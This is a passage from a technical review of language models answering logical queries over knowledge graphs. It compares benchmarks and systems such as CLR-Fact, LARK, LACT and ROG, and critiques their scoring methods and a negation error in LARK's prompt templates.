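| Questions | GPT-3.5, FB15k-237 | GPT-4, FB15k-237 | GPT-4o, FB15k-237 | GPT-3.5, PrimeKG | GPT-4, PrimeKG | GPT-4o, PrimeKG |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Projection | 33.22 | 35.78 | 38.44 | 13.97 | 15.50 | 18.63 |
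| Intersection | 24.56 | 27.02 | 28.39 | 16.51 | 14.44 | 22.56 |
| Union | 30.42 | 39.87 | 39.59 | 11.77 | 18.35 | 20.15 |
| Negation | 14.21 | 22.14 | 25.00 | 6.68 | 7.79 | 12.55 |
| Depth 1 | 26.81 | 36.30 | 35.71 | 13.51 | 14.54 | 19.86 |
| Depth 2 | 24.47 | 28.30 | 31.56 | 11.34 | 13.97 | 17.90 |
| Depth 3 | 21.14 | 23.78 | 26.86 | 9.43 | 10.60 | 14.56 |
| All | 24.73 | 30.51 | 32.25 | 11.81 | 13.54 | 18.02 |

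All eight models scored lowest on negation on both graphs. On FB15k-237, the models scored much lower on intersections than on projections, but on PrimeKG, five of the eight, including GPT-4o, scored highest on intersections.

Scores generally fall as queries get deeper, but not for plain chains of relations. On FB15k-237, Llama 2 70B, Mixtral 8x7B and GPT-4 average 41.62 on chains of one relation (1p), 33.52 on two (2p) and 36.84 on three (3p). Each model does better on 3p than on 2p. *CLR-Fact* suggests this is because longer chains more often involve well-known entities. The sampler follows random links back from the answer, so a longer chain is more likely to reach entities with many links, such as the United States. Language models have seen more text about such entities. A chain that starts from one also tends to have many correct answers, which makes it easier to name ten correct ones.

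### The set-operation test

To measure how much the last operation lowers the score, *CLR-Fact* splits each question that ends in an intersection or a union into two sub-questions. For example, "Who acted in A and directed B?" becomes "Who acted in A?" and "Who directed B?" The "before" score is the average of the model's scores on the two sub-questions, answered separately, weighted by the number of true answers to each. The "after" score is the model's score on the whole question.

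| Graph | Model | Intersection: before | Intersection: after | Union: before | Union: after |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| FB15k-237 | GPT-3.5 | 47.96 | 24.56 | 38.18 | 30.42 |
| FB15k-237 | Text-Davinci-003 | 50.28 | 28.96 | 38.57 | 32.74 |
| FB15k-237 | Mixtral 8x7B | 43.05 | 24.92 | 33.92 | 26.88 |
| PrimeKG | GPT-3.5 | 57.39 | 16.51 | 26.40 | 11.77 |
| PrimeKG | Text-Davinci-003 | 49.82 | 13.39 | 21.51 | 10.61 |
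| PrimeKG | Mixtral 8x7B | 43.38 | 13.43 | 21.42 | 11.51 |

*CLR-Fact* concludes that language models do well on unions but poorly on intersections, and suggests that intersections are harder because the model has to leave out names that were correct for a sub-question. That may be true, but this test can't establish it, because a model with perfect logic could produce the same pattern.

One reason is that precision@10 always divides by ten, even when a question has fewer than ten answers. Suppose 20 people acted in one film, 15 acted in another, and three of them acted in both. A model that can list both casts in full can name ten correct people for each sub-question, so its "before" score is 100%. Asked who acted in both films, it names all three and scores 30%. Asked who acted in either film, it can name ten of the 32 people and score 100%. The test would show a loss of 70 points on the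 intersection and none on the union, although the model made no mistakes. Dividing by the number of true answers whenever there are fewer than ten would fix this.

How much this affects the published figures depends on how many small answer sets the benchmark contains. *CLR-Fact* states no minimum size, and its sampling algorithm guarantees only the one answer from which it starts. But the questions may also have been selected by a rule the paper does not state. The intersection and union questions have the same six pairs of sub-question types, and the algorithm samples them in much the same way, so their "before" scores should be similar. Yet on PrimeKG, GPT-3.5 scored 57.39 before intersections and 26.40 before unions. A rule that discarded small intersections could explain the gap, because a large intersection requires two large sets, and it is easier to name ten correct members of a large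 set. Such a rule would weaken the ceiling effect but also make the sub-questions unusually easy.

Weighting by the number of true answers also favours the sub-questions. If one sub-question has 90 true answers and a score of 80%, and the other has 10 and a score of 20%, their weighted average is 74%. That is a poor baseline for an intersection, which depends equally on both conditions, including the one the model answers poorly.

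Missing facts also hurt intersections more than unions, even when every answer set is large enough. Suppose two films have the same cast of ten people, and a model applies the logic perfectly but recalls each acting credit independently with a probability of 0.7. On average, it lists seven people for each film. To include someone in the intersection, the model has to recall both of that person's credits, so it finds 4.9 people on average (0.7 · 0.7 = 0.49). It finds 9.1 for the union, where either credit is enough.

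For GPT-3.5 on FB15k-237, this calculation squares the "before" score of 47.96% and predicts 23% on intersections, close to the actual 24.56%. On PrimeKG it predicts 33%, twice the actual 16.51%, so something else must have lowered the score there. This is only a rough check, because precision@10 is not the probability of remembering a fact.

The smaller loss on unions is harder to explain. A union has at least as many answers as either sub-question, and every correct answer to a sub-question is also correct for the union, so a model could ignore half of the question and still score well. GPT-3.5 nonetheless lost almost 8 points on FB15k-237 and almost 15 on PrimeKG. The ceiling and missing facts can't account for these losses. The weighting may explain part of them, but the rest probably comes from difficulty in reading or executing the longer question.

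### Missing facts and failed operations

One answer in *CLR-Fact* contains both a factual and a logical error. Mixtral was asked to name ten actors who appeared in *The Expendables* and also in some film that Joel Silver produced. It wrongly treated *The Expendables* as a film that Silver could have produced, and concluded that the two sets of actors must be the same. Three of the ten names it gave were correct (Sylvester Stallone, Jason Statham and Jet Li). The score of 30% does not show that the model both got a fact wrong and failed to intersect the sets. The three correct names are weak evidence of reasoning, since anyone listing the cast of *The Expendables* would include them.

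A model may also store a fact but be unable to recall it. Calderon, Ben-David and colleagues (2026), in *Empty Shelves or Lost Keys?*, tested 13 models on 2,150 facts from Wikipedia. They count a fact as stored if the model can supply it when given the preceding text of the article, and as known only if the model can also answer four differently worded questions about it, two in each direction. GPT-5 and Gemini 3 had stored 95% to 98% of the facts, but failed to recall 25% to 33% of them without reasoning first.

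The direction of a question matters for graph queries because projections often follow a relation backwards. If most text about Ada lists her films, then "Which films did Ada act in?" follows the order of the text, while "Who acted in film A?" reverses it. Calderon and colleagues found that models struggle more with reverse questions, but not when they only have to pick the answer from several options. So a model that omits Ada from the cast of film A may well have the fact stored.

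Asking about each step separately is a more direct way to tell missing facts from failed operations. *Omanic* (Gu, Tong and colleagues, 2026) did this with 967 multiple-choice questions of four steps each. One question asks which political party in the home country of *Candida*'s author was founded a certain number of years before 1968, where the number is how many three-person committees can be formed from seven people. The model has to identify Bernard Shaw, then Ireland, calculate 35, and name Fine Gael.

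Across the models analysed, accuracy on the whole question was only about 60% even when the model had answered each of the four steps correctly in isolation. In most of these failures, the model knew the facts but did not combine them correctly, though it may have guessed some of the steps, since each had only four options. Letting the models write out their reasoning raised accuracy by 21.9 points on these questions, but did not raise it when three of the four steps were wrong.

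### Why reasoning raises scores

Written reasoning helps a model recall facts, so the gains it brings may not all come from better logic. *Thinking to Recall* (Gekhman, Aharoni and colleagues, 2026) compared three models with their reasoning switched on and off, mostly on questions about a single fact. All three did better with it on, although most of the questions needed hardly any reasoning. Better recall may therefore explain part of the gain in *CLR-Fact*, where giving GPT-3.5 worked solutions as examples raised its score on negation from 10.64 to 24.33 on FB15k-237.

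They found two reasons why reasoning improves accuracy. One is the extra computation. When they replaced Gemini 2.5 Flash's reasoning with the sentence "Let me think.", repeated to the same length, its accuracy was still higher than with reasoning off (26.2% against 20.6% on one set of questions, and 55.4% against 45.7% on another). The other is that recalling related facts makes the answer easier to recall. Giving the model a short list of facts from its reasoning, with any statements of the answer removed, produced most of the gain even with reasoning off. However, answers were more often wrong when the reasoning contained invented facts.

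Gekhman and colleagues also found no evidence that reasoning helped more on complex questions than on simple ones, but only about a tenth of the questions in that comparison were complex, so the estimate is imprecise. Gu and colleagues provide better evidence on combining facts. They found that written reasoning helped models combine facts they already had, and that it also raised GPT-5.4's accuracy on the first step alone from 85.6% to 93.8%.

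Another approach is to give the model a correct plan. Madhwal, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Decomposed Prompting Does Not Fix Knowledge Gaps*, split 1,433 multi-step questions into sub-questions, checked every split by hand, and compared nine models with and without the sub-questions. Qwen2.5-72B improved from 31.7% to 61.0% on the Bamboogle set when it answered the sub-questions one at a time. GPT-5.1 gained little or nothing on most sets and fell from 53.9% to 46.1% on the harder MuSiQue set.

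GPT-5.1 reasons before it answers, so it can probably split most questions into steps itself. Its remaining errors are therefore unlikely to come from poor planning, but they could come from either missing facts or mistakes in carrying out the plan.

### How far the picture has changed

These later studies show large gains on chains of facts, but none reruns the questions from *CLR-Fact* or repeats its comparison of intersections and unions. Greenblatt (2026), in *Recent LLMs can do 2-hop and 3-hop latent (no-CoT) reasoning*, tested models that had to answer immediately, on questions such as which element has an atomic number equal to the age at which Tesla died. GPT-4 got 9.7% of the two-step questions and 3.9% of the three-step questions right. Gemini 3 Pro got 60% and 34% when the numbers from 1 to 300 were added after the question to allow more computation. Every model was at or near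 chance on four-step questions. Gemini's reasoning cannot be switched off, so Greenblatt counted any answer with visible reasoning as wrong, but notes a small chance that some reasoning went undetected.

Most of these tests require a single answer, whereas many graph queries return a set. *MoNaCo* (2025) is closer to the graph setting, with 1,315 questions that require combining facts from 43 Wikipedia pages on average. Without any documents, GPT-4 Turbo had an F1 of 42.6%, GPT-4o 49.0%, GPT-5 60.1% and o3 61.2%. In a separate test on the intermediate steps, 75% to 80% of the names GPT-4o gave were correct, but the share of the full list it found fell sharply as the list grew.

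Giving GPT-4o and Llama 3.1 405B all the relevant documents raised their F1 by only about 10 points, to at most 58.7%. Missing facts therefore explain only part of their errors, although finding facts in dozens of documents is itself difficult.

*SynthWorlds* (2025) isolates the contribution of memory by asking equivalent questions about a world with real names and a parallel world with invented ones. Without documents, models scored about 20 in the real world and almost zero in the invented one, so closed-book scores depend heavily on what a model has read. They also vary with the scoring method. On MuSiQue, *Hi-Q* (2026) reports an exact match of 25.0% and an F1 of 37.6% for GPT-5, against 13.1% and 21.7% for GPT-4o mini. The 53.9% for GPT-5.1 isn't directly comparable with either GPT-5 score, because it was measured on a different selection of questions and a language model judged whether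 answers had the same meaning.

The evidence on biomedical graphs is weaker. *BioHopR* (Kim, Abdulle and Wu, 2025) uses questions generated from PrimeKG, the graph on which *CLR-Fact* recorded its lowest scores. Each question has about 37 correct answers on average, and a model is asked for only one, which avoids the ceiling on precision@10. The best model, o3-mini, scored 37.93% on one-step questions and 14.57% on two-step questions. But GPT-4o and GPT-4o mini also scored exactly 14.57% on the 7,633 two-step questions, although they scored 32.88% and 28.11% on one-step questions. Kim and colleagues suggest that the models share some capability, but a fault in the evaluation seems more likely.

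Sarabadani, Rahsepar Fard and Jeirani (2026), in *Benchmarking Large Language Models on Heterogeneous Cognitive and Biomedical Knowledge Graphs*, report much higher figures for GPT-5.1 on five other graphs. Without access to the graphs, GPT-5.1 scored an exact match of 92% on single-step questions, 80% on multi-step questions and 78% on questions that combine several parts of the graphs. The last group has only 30 questions, and no whole number of correct answers out of 30 gives 78%, so the figure must be an average over several runs or an error.

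## Language models answering from facts placed in the prompt

When the prompt contains the relevant triples, a model does not have to recall them, but it still has to find the right ones, apply each operator in the query and use the results in later steps. LARK (Language-guided Abstract Reasoning over Knowledge graphs) is an early system of this kind. Choudhary and Reddy tested it in 2023 on the benchmarks used for embedding-based systems.

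### How LARK works

A whole graph is far too large for a prompt, so a program prepares each query in four steps:

1. It replaces every entity and relation name with an ID, which also shortens the prompt.
2. It collects triples by starting from the entities in the query and following the query's relations for up to three links. It stops when the prompt reaches 4,096 tokens (the word fragments that a model reads), the limit of Meta's Llama 2.
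3. It splits the query into single operations, using a fixed rule for each query type.
4. It sends the model one prompt per operation, together with the triples. If an operation depends on an earlier one, the program inserts the model's earlier answer.

Take the ip query "In which films did people act who acted in A and directed B?" Films A and B become e1 and e2, Ada, Ben and Cara become e3, e4 and e5, and "acted in" and "directed" become r1 and r2. The program collects the six acting and directing triples and leaves out the three birth years. The model then gets four prompts:

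| The prompt asks for | Correct answer |
|---|---|
| Entities connected to e1 by r1 | e3, e4, e5 |
| Entities connected to e2 by r2 | e3, e4 |
| The intersection of the first two answers | e3, e4 |
| Entities connected to any of these by r1 | e1, e2 |

Finally, the program turns e1 and e2 back into A and B.

Errors carry over because each prompt contains the model's own earlier answers. If the model leaves Ada out of the second answer, the intersection is {Ben} and the final answer is {A}, which lacks B. If it leaves out Ben instead, the final answer is still {A, B}, because Ada acted in both films. A correct final answer therefore does not prove every step was correct.

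The token limit can cause errors too. LARK collects triples depth-first, following one branch to its end before starting the next. If the prompt had room for only three triples, all three could be about Ada. The model would then answer that only Ada acted in A, which is correct for those triples but not for the full graph.

Choudhary and Reddy also ran LARK with the original names. Scores rose by 0.01% on simple projections and fell by 0.7% to 1.4% on more complex queries. They attribute the drop to longer prompts, which left less room for triples.

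### Where LARK scores higher and lower

The six rival systems are GQE, Query2Box, BetaE, CQD, and two that place queries in hyperbolic space, HQE and HypE. For each query type, the table compares LARK's MRR with the best score among these six.

| Query type | FB15k: LARK | FB15k: best rival | FB15k-237: LARK | FB15k-237: best rival | NELL995: LARK | NELL995: best rival |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
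| 1p | 73.6 | 79.4 (CQD) | 70.0 | 49.0 (HypE) | 83.2 | 53.0 (BetaE) |
| 2p | 49.3 | 43.9 (HypE) | 36.9 | 34.3 (HypE) | 42.3 | 30.6 (HypE) |
| 3p | 35.1 | 33.0 (HypE) | 24.5 | 23.7 (HypE) | 31.0 | 27.9 (HypE) |
| 2i | 67.8 | 74.0 (CQD) | 44.3 | 33.9 (HypE) | 49.9 | 39.8 (CQD) |
| 3i | 62.6 | 78.2 (CQD) | 43.1 | 44.0 (HypE) | 48.7 | 49.0 (CQD) |
| ip | 29.3 | 70.0 (CQD) | 23.2 | 25.3 (CQD) | 23.1 | 31.8 (HypE) |
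| pi | 54.5 | 43.3 (CQD) | 45.6 | 30.5 (HypE) | 23.0 | 22.0 (CQD) |
| 2u | 51.9 | 48.4 (CQD) | 56.6 | 41.0 (HypE) | 20.1 | 21.3 (HQE) |
| up | 37.7 | 37.4 (HypE) | 25.4 | 26.0 (HypE) | 37.2 | 26.4 (HypE) |

LARK scores higher in 17 of the 27 comparisons. Its largest leads are on single-link queries, where it scores 70.0 on FB15k-237 against 44.5 for CQD. On 3i and ip queries, at least one rival scores higher than LARK on every graph.

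Choudhary and Reddy report that LARK improves on earlier systems by an average of 35% to 84%, but its lead depends heavily on which system it is compared with. On FB15k-237, LARK's average over the nine query types is 87% higher than CQD's but only 23% higher than HypE's. On FB15k, CQD averages 53.0 and LARK 51.3. They attribute CQD's strong results on FB15k to the known leak of many test facts into the training set, which helps systems that train on it. This doesn't explain LARK's lower scores on 3i and ip in the other two graphs.

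For queries with negation, the LARK paper compares LARK only with BetaE, which it describes as the only existing system that supports them. However, GNN-QE and the fuzzy-logic system from 2021 could already answer such queries. LARK scores higher than BetaE in 11 of 15 comparisons, with its largest leads on the inp and pin query types.

They attribute LARK's low scores on 3in and pni to long prompts. That is plausible for 3in, where only 26% to 47% of the prompts fit within 4,096 tokens, depending on the graph. But at least 95% of the pni prompts fit, so the low pni scores must have another cause.

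### Model size and the token limit

On FB15k-237, the full set of triples fit within the limit for 99.9% of 1p queries, 67.7% of 2i queries, 50.5% of ip queries and 48.3% of 3i queries. The longest prompt, for a 3p query, would have needed 208,616 tokens.

To estimate the effect of a higher token limit, Choudhary and Reddy replaced Llama 2 with GPT-3.5 on samples of 1,000 queries for each query type and graph, and reported gains of 29% to 40%. GPT-3.5 is also a stronger model, so the test can't show how much of the gain came from the higher limit. The model mattered for up queries on FB15k-237, where the score rose from 5.6 with Llama 2 13B to 28.1 with GPT-3.5 even though none of these queries needs more than 981 tokens. The 5.6 is puzzling, because Llama 2 13B scores 25.4 on the full set of up queries.

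Half of the up prompts are at most two tokens longer than the shortest one, which leaves no room for another triple. An answer to an up query normally depends on at least two linked triples, so the program may often have collected too few.

The reported effect of model size is also too large. Choudhary and Reddy report that moving from the 7-billion-parameter Llama 2 to the 13-billion-parameter version improved scores on FB15k-237 by 123%, the average of the percentage gains on 14 query types. But for the nine types without negation, their comparison uses the larger model's scores on FB15k instead of FB15k-237. Almost a third of the 123% comes from one of these types, 2i, where the score appears to rise from 10.6 to 67.8. With the FB15k-237 scores from the main results, the average score over all 14 types rises from 20.0 to 30.4, a gain of 52%, and the smaller model is slightly ahead on 1p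 and ip.

### LACT: training on solved queries

LARK uses Llama 2 without further training. Xia, Ding and colleagues instead fine-tune a 7-billion-parameter model on solved queries. They describe their system, LACT, in *Improving Complex Reasoning over Knowledge Graph with Logic-Aware Curriculum Tuning* (AAAI 2025).

Each training example contains a set of triples, a query and a written solution. A program produces the solution by drawing the query as a tree with the answer at the root and splitting any operation on more than two branches into two-branch operations. It then lists the operations from the leaves up. For the ip query about films A and B, the solution would follow the same four steps as LARK's prompts, but LACT writes them all in one response.

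Xia and colleagues train on mostly easy queries first and move to mostly difficult ones, an approach called curriculum learning. They measure difficulty by the number of operations, so a 1p query counts as 1 and a 2i query, which has two projections and an intersection, counts as 3. The first of three training stages uses 80% easy, 10% medium and 10% difficult examples. The second uses 80% medium examples, and the third uses 80% difficult ones.

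The table shows the average MRR over the nine query types without negation. The averages for LARK and LACT are calculated from the scores for individual query types, because the averages Xia and colleagues print for them do not match those scores. For LACT on FB15k-237, for example, they print 57.0 instead of 49.9. The last group of rows includes ROG, a later system that keeps LARK's plan.

| Scores from | System | FB15k | FB15k-237 | NELL995 |
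|---|---|---|---|---|
| Choudhary and Reddy | GQE | 28.0 | 16.3 | 18.6 |
| | CQD | 53.0 | 21.9 | 27.7 |
| | LARK | 51.3 | 41.1 | 39.8 |
| Xia and colleagues | GQE | 28.0 | 16.3 | 18.6 |
| | CQD | 58.2 | 22.3 | 28.6 |
| | QTO | 74.0 | 33.5 | 32.9 |
| | LARK | 51.1 | 43.8 | 41.6 |
| | LACT | 76.5 | 49.9 | 47.8 |
| ROG papers | GQE | 43.4 | – | 30.1 |
| | CQD | 55.8 | – | 43.2 |
| | ROG | 65.4 | – | 57.4 |

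LACT has the highest average on all three graphs in its own comparison. It leads QTO by 2.5 points on FB15k and by about 15 points on the other two. On FB15k-237, however, LARK scores higher than LACT on 2u queries (62.8 against 56.5), and QTO scores higher on 3i queries (56.8 against 54.5).

The lead over LARK is uncertain by a few points because LARK's scores here differ from those Choudhary and Reddy published. On NELL995, four of the scores here match LARK's published Hits@3 rather than its MRR.

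The comparison also casts doubt on LARK's weakness on ip queries. Xia and colleagues print the same numbers for GQE, Query2Box and BetaE, but with the ip and pi columns swapped, so one of the two papers has mislabelled them. If the error is in the LARK paper and also affects the CQD scores, LARK would have the best ip score on FB15k-237 but would lose its lead on pi queries on FB15k.

Xia and colleagues' comparison on negation queries includes the competing methods that the LARK paper left out. GNN-QE averages 38.6 across the five negation types on FB15k, about twice LARK's published average of 19.4. LARK is slightly ahead of GNN-QE on the other two graphs. LACT averages 56.0 on FB15k, 21.8 on FB15k-237 and 17.2 on NELL995.

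Xia and colleagues also measured what each part of the training contributes, using accuracy on difficult FB15k queries. Averaged over the 14 query types, the results are:

| Training | Accuracy (%) |
|---|---|
| None | 41.4 |
| Solved queries, answers only | 60.0 |
| Answers only, easy to difficult | 62.5 |
| With written steps | 66.0 |
| With written steps, easy to difficult | 75.3 |

Ordinary training on queries and answers produces the largest single gain, 18.6 points. Ordering the examples by difficulty adds only 2.5 points on its own but 9.3 points when the examples include written steps.

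This training could teach the model facts as well as logic, because the examples come from the same graphs as the test queries. Xia and colleagues intend the training to supply missing knowledge. They found that accuracy rose with the share of the necessary triples in the prompt, but LACT still answered some queries when the prompt contained none of these triples. For those answers, it must have used its memory or guessed the missing links.

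LACT also discards every example that exceeds the token limit, whereas LARK cuts it short. The discard rule appears in the description of LACT's training data. If it was also applied to the test queries, LACT's scores leave out the queries with the most triples.

### ROG: LARK's plan with different retrieval

*A Large Language Model Based Method for Complex Logical Reasoning* (Zhang, Wang and colleagues, 2025) presents ROG, a system that keeps LARK's IDs, single-operation prompts and stored intermediate answers. ROG uses a ChatGLM model and stores the triples in the graph database Neo4j.

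A second paper, *ROG* (Zhang, Wang and colleagues, 2026), describes the retrieval in more detail. ROG collects triples separately for each operation and can start from entities found in earlier steps. If there are too many triples, it prioritizes those whose relation appears in the current operation. In the film example, the prompt for "who directed B?" would contain the two directing triples before any acting credits. For negation, ROG builds the set of entities to exclude and subtracts it at the end. The model must return a plain list of IDs, or the word NONE for an empty set.

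These changes address real weaknesses in LARK, but the papers do not show how much they help. ROG's reported scores are much higher than LARK's, for instance 62.0 against 29.3 on ip queries over FB15k, but the ROG papers also report higher scores for competing methods. GQE scores 55.9 on 2p queries over FB15k in the ROG papers and 15.3 in the LARK paper. With a gap that large for the same method, the queries, the scoring or the implementation of GQE must differ between the papers.

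In the ROG papers, ROG's average is 17% higher than CQD's on FB15k and 33% higher on NELL995. Neither paper compares ROG with LARK or removes one component at a time, so the gain could come from the retrieval, the subtraction or a different language model. The two papers report identical scores, so the second adds no evidence about accuracy.

### Restricting the output to the graph

LARK and its successors give the model triples but do not force it to use them. Constrained decoding controls the output directly. A language model assigns a score, called a logit, to every token that could come next, and constrained decoding sets the logits of forbidden tokens to minus infinity so the model cannot output them.

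*Graph-constrained Reasoning* (2024) stores the paths around a question as a trie, a tree in which paths that begin alike share a branch. It can build the trie in advance or when a question arrives. In the film graph, a path that starts at film A and reaches Cara can continue with "acted in" but not with "directed", because Cara has no directing credit, so the model cannot write that she directed B. *Efficient and Asymptotically Unbiased Constrained Decoding for Large Language Models* (2025) points out a practical drawback. The trie usually runs on an ordinary processor while the model runs on a graphics processor, so the two must exchange data at every token.

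A path can exist in the graph and still be irrelevant to the question. Li, Liu and colleagues (2025), in *Last Layer Logits to Logic*, therefore add a step that favours relevant paths. A small model first picks out the paths whose wording is most similar to the question. The main model then processes two prompts, one with these paths and one with the paths masked. The new logit is

new logit = 2 · (logit with the paths) − (logit without them)

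If a token's logit is 3 with the paths in the prompt and 1 without them, its new score is 2 · 3 − 1 = 5. A token whose logit is 4 in both cases stays at 4 and now ranks below the first token. The system then blocks every token that would lead outside the graph.

Li and colleagues tested this on questions in ordinary English. With Llama 3.1 8B, the top answer was correct for 95.4% of the questions in WebQSP and 80.8% in the harder ComplexWebQuestions (CWQ), compared with 92.2% and 75.8% for *Graph-constrained Reasoning*. Removing both the block on tokens outside the graph and the step that favours relevant paths lowered accuracy to 57.6% on WebQSP and 59.7% on CWQ. On CWQ, removing only the block lowered accuracy by 1.3 percentage points, while removing only the path step lowered it by 6.8.

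The survey *Graph-Mediated Large Language Model Systems in the Agentic Era* (2026) reports a similar result for *Graph-constrained Reasoning*. Without the constraint, its accuracy on CWQ hardly changed, but far fewer of its correct answers came with a path that exists in the graph, so they were harder to check.

F1 is the more useful score for queries that ask for every matching entity, and the gains in F1 are smaller. The full system of Li and colleagues has an F1 of 45.0 on CWQ, compared with 38.0 without either step. They acknowledge that it returns some wrong paths along with the right ones. Negation is also difficult. For "who acted in A but not in B?", the path from A to Ada is in the graph, so the constraint permits it even though Ada also acted in B and is therefore a wrong answer.

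### Chains of relations

Systems that explore a graph step by step often use beam search, as CQD does, which can discard correct answers early. *Compositional Chain-of-Relations for Faithful Knowledge Graph Question Answering with Large Language Models* (Liu, Zhou and Wang, 2026) gives the example "Which American directors have worked with actors who won the Best Actor Oscar?" The graph lists 97 winners, so a search that keeps three of them loses every director who worked only with the other 94.

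The CCoR system searches for relations instead. The model builds a chain such as "award winner, worked with" from the relations available in the graph, and it can go back if a chain seems wrong. A second chain expresses the condition, here that the director's nationality is American. A program runs both chains as one SPARQL query, so all 97 winners remain in the search.

On CWQ with GPT-4.1-mini, CCoR had an F1 of 57.8. F1 fell to 52.0 when the model judged the conditions from memory instead of using the second chain. Removing backtracking as well lowered it to 50.0, and also ignoring the conditions lowered it to 42.8.

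On 500 CWQ questions with explicit conditions, replacing GPT-4.1-mini with the newer GPT-5.4-mini raised F1 only slightly, from 62.3 to 65.1, but had a larger effect on how much the answers relied on the graph. Liu and colleagues give an answer one point if it comes entirely from the graph, half a point if the model filters the graph's candidates from memory, and none if the model answers from memory alone. The average score rose from 61.9% to 77.3%. Combining the two chains gives their intersection, which suits "and" but does not by itself express "not".

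### Longer prompts and newer models

Choudhary and Reddy expected higher token limits to remove much of LARK's difficulty. Limits have since risen far above 4,096 tokens, but no one appears to have published a test of current reasoning models on LARK's queries. The available evidence comes from simpler tasks.

A model may accept a long prompt without being able to use all of it. In *DySCO* (2026), models had to follow a path through a long list of links. Each entity on the path had exactly one outgoing link, so the path never branched. The share of correct steps still fell from nearly 100% to about 20% as the list grew to 32,000 tokens.

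Stronger models do much better on GraphWalks, a test from OpenAI. According to *TrajLong* (2026), the prompt lists the links of a graph, and the model must name either the entities at a given distance from a starting point or all entities that link directly to a given one. On the distance questions, GPT-5.2 leads LLM Stats' *Graphwalks BFS &lt;128k* ranking, for prompts under 128,000 tokens, with 94%, compared with an average of 66% for all ranked models. Claude Mythos Preview leads the *Graphwalks BFS &gt;128k* ranking, for longer prompts, with 80%, compared with an average of 35%.

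A distance question resembles a chain of projections that repeats a single relation. It requires no intersection, union or negation, and the model does not have to tell one relation from another. The number of steps is only a rough measure of difficulty. *Trace as State* (2026) notes that difficulty also depends on how many entities the model must track at each step and on the structure of the graph.

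Snorkel AI's *SnorkelGraph*, a set of computer-generated graph problems, shows a similar improvement across models, from 63% for GPT-4.1 to 84.5% for GPT-5.4. The questions in *GraphWalk* (2026, unrelated to OpenAI's test) are closer to LARK's queries. *GraphWalk* puts a whole random graph in the prompt and includes questions with negation, such as which entities have a link to one type of entity but not to another. However, it tests seven older models, ranging from GPT-4o to o4-mini, each on only ten questions of each type.

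## Describing the logical operators in words

A symbolic engine or an embedding-based system has built-in operators, so a query only has to name them. A language model has to infer from the prompt what to do. The operator description is the wording in the prompt that states what an operation such as intersection or negation does. If this description is wrong, the model gets a different question from the one the reference answer is for.

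### From formulas to prompts

The table shows how LARK and *CLR-Fact* would put "Who acted in A and directed B?" to a model, slightly shortened.

| Form | Text |
|---|---|
| Formula | acted(V?, A) ∧ directed(V?, B) |
| LARK, one full prompt | Assume that E is the set of entities connected to e1 by r1, and F is the set connected to e2 by r2. Which entities are in the intersection of E and F? |
| LARK, decomposed prompts | (1) Which entities are connected to e1 by r1? (2) Which entities are connected to e2 by r2? (3) Which entities are in the intersection of [answer 1] and [answer 2]? |
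| Numbered sets (CLR-Fact) | Set v1, which is a set of people, acted in film A. Set v2, which is a set of people, directed film B. The intersection of v1 and v2 is v3. Name 10 entities from v3. |

LARK has one fixed template for each query type. In *CLR-Fact*, a program starts from the entities named in the query and works towards the answer, adding a sentence for each operation. For projections, it uses a sentence written by hand for that relation, which also gives the kind of entity in the set, such as drugs or politicians. The program numbers each new set in order, so later sentences can refer to it without ambiguity. The questions average 93 words, and those with three projections in a row average 133.

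LARK's phrase "connected to" leaves out the direction of a relation. This causes no ambiguity in the film graph, where people act in films and never the reverse. But with the relation "parent of", both Ada's parents and her children are connected to Ada. The hand-written sentences in *CLR-Fact* usually make the direction clear.

Three human raters checked each of 260 *CLR-Fact* questions, and by majority vote they judged 98.5% of the questions clear enough to answer. This tested only clarity, so a question that passed could still be a wrong translation of the query.

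### The negation error

LARK's templates contain such a mistake. For "not linked to B by r", Choudhary and Reddy write that an entity is connected to B "by any relation other than" r. Written as formulas, with "acted in" as the relation, the two conditions are:

intended: ¬acted(x, B)
as worded: there is some relation r, other than "acted in", for which r(x, B) is true

The correct answer to "Who acted in A but not in B?" is {Ben, Cara}. Under LARK's wording, the second set contains everyone with a link to B other than acting in it, which means its directors, Ada and Ben. Both also acted in A, so the intersection is {Ada, Ben}. This wrongly includes Ada, who both acted in B and directed it, and omits Cara, who has no link to B. Ben is correctly included, but only because he directed B.

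In a large graph, most entities are in Cara's position. Suppose 20 people acted in one film and two of them also acted in another. The correct answer to "Who acted in the first film but not the second?" has 18 names, but perhaps none of those 18 people has any link to the second film.

The decomposed prompts for 2in and 3in contain another mistake, since they put "any relation other than" into the positive conditions as well. The table shows what a model would answer if it had all nine triples of the film graph and followed the templates exactly. This assumes that the model corrects some mislabelled sets in the full prompts, and that the excluded relation in the first 2in prompt is r1, where the paper prints e1.

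| Type | Question | Correct answer | Full prompt | Decomposed prompts |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2in | Who acted in A but not in B? | Ben, Cara | Ada, Ben | nobody |
| 3in | Who acted in A and directed B but did not act in B? | Ben | Ada, Ben | nobody |
| inp | Which films did people direct who acted in A but not in B? | B | B | B |
| pin | Who acted in some film with Ada in it, but did not direct B? | Cara | Ada | Ada |
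| pni | Who acted in A, but in no film that Ben directed? | Ben, Cara | Ada, Ben | Ada, Ben |

LARK's retrieval would make the 2in result worse. It collects only triples whose relations appear in the query, and the only relation in this query is "acted in". The prompt would contain no directing triples, so even the full prompt would produce an empty answer.

The published scores suggest that the model did not follow these templates literally, or that the experiment used different prompts from the printed ones. As printed, the decomposed 2in prompts negate the positive condition too, so they should do much worse than the full prompt. Instead, they did slightly better on all three graphs (17.5 against 16.5 on FB15k, 7.0 against 6.1 on FB15k-237, and 10.4 against 8.9 on NELL995). The wording may still have contributed to LARK's low scores on negation, but it can't explain the whole pattern,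 because pin and pni queries share the error but score 16.8 and 3.5 on FB15k-237.

The simplest repair is to define F as the people who did act in B, and then ask which entities are in E but not in F. This avoids both the complement and the phrase about other relations. *GraphWalk* places the negation correctly in its queries about entities linked to one type but not another:

(∃y P(x, y)) ∧ ¬(∃z Q(x, z))

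The negation sign stands outside "there is some", so an entity with no links of the second kind qualifies. *GraphWalk* has a separate query type for links whose property differs from a given value. That type requires a link to exist, as LARK's wording does.

A model can also misread a correctly worded query. *Which bird does not have wings* (2026), which introduces graph questions with negative conditions, cites earlier findings that language models tend to ignore "not" and answer the affirmative question. In the film example, ignoring "not" would give {Ada}, the only person who acted in both films. The three readings therefore give three different answers, so a benchmark made of such cases could be used to distinguish a misread "not" from a badly worded one.

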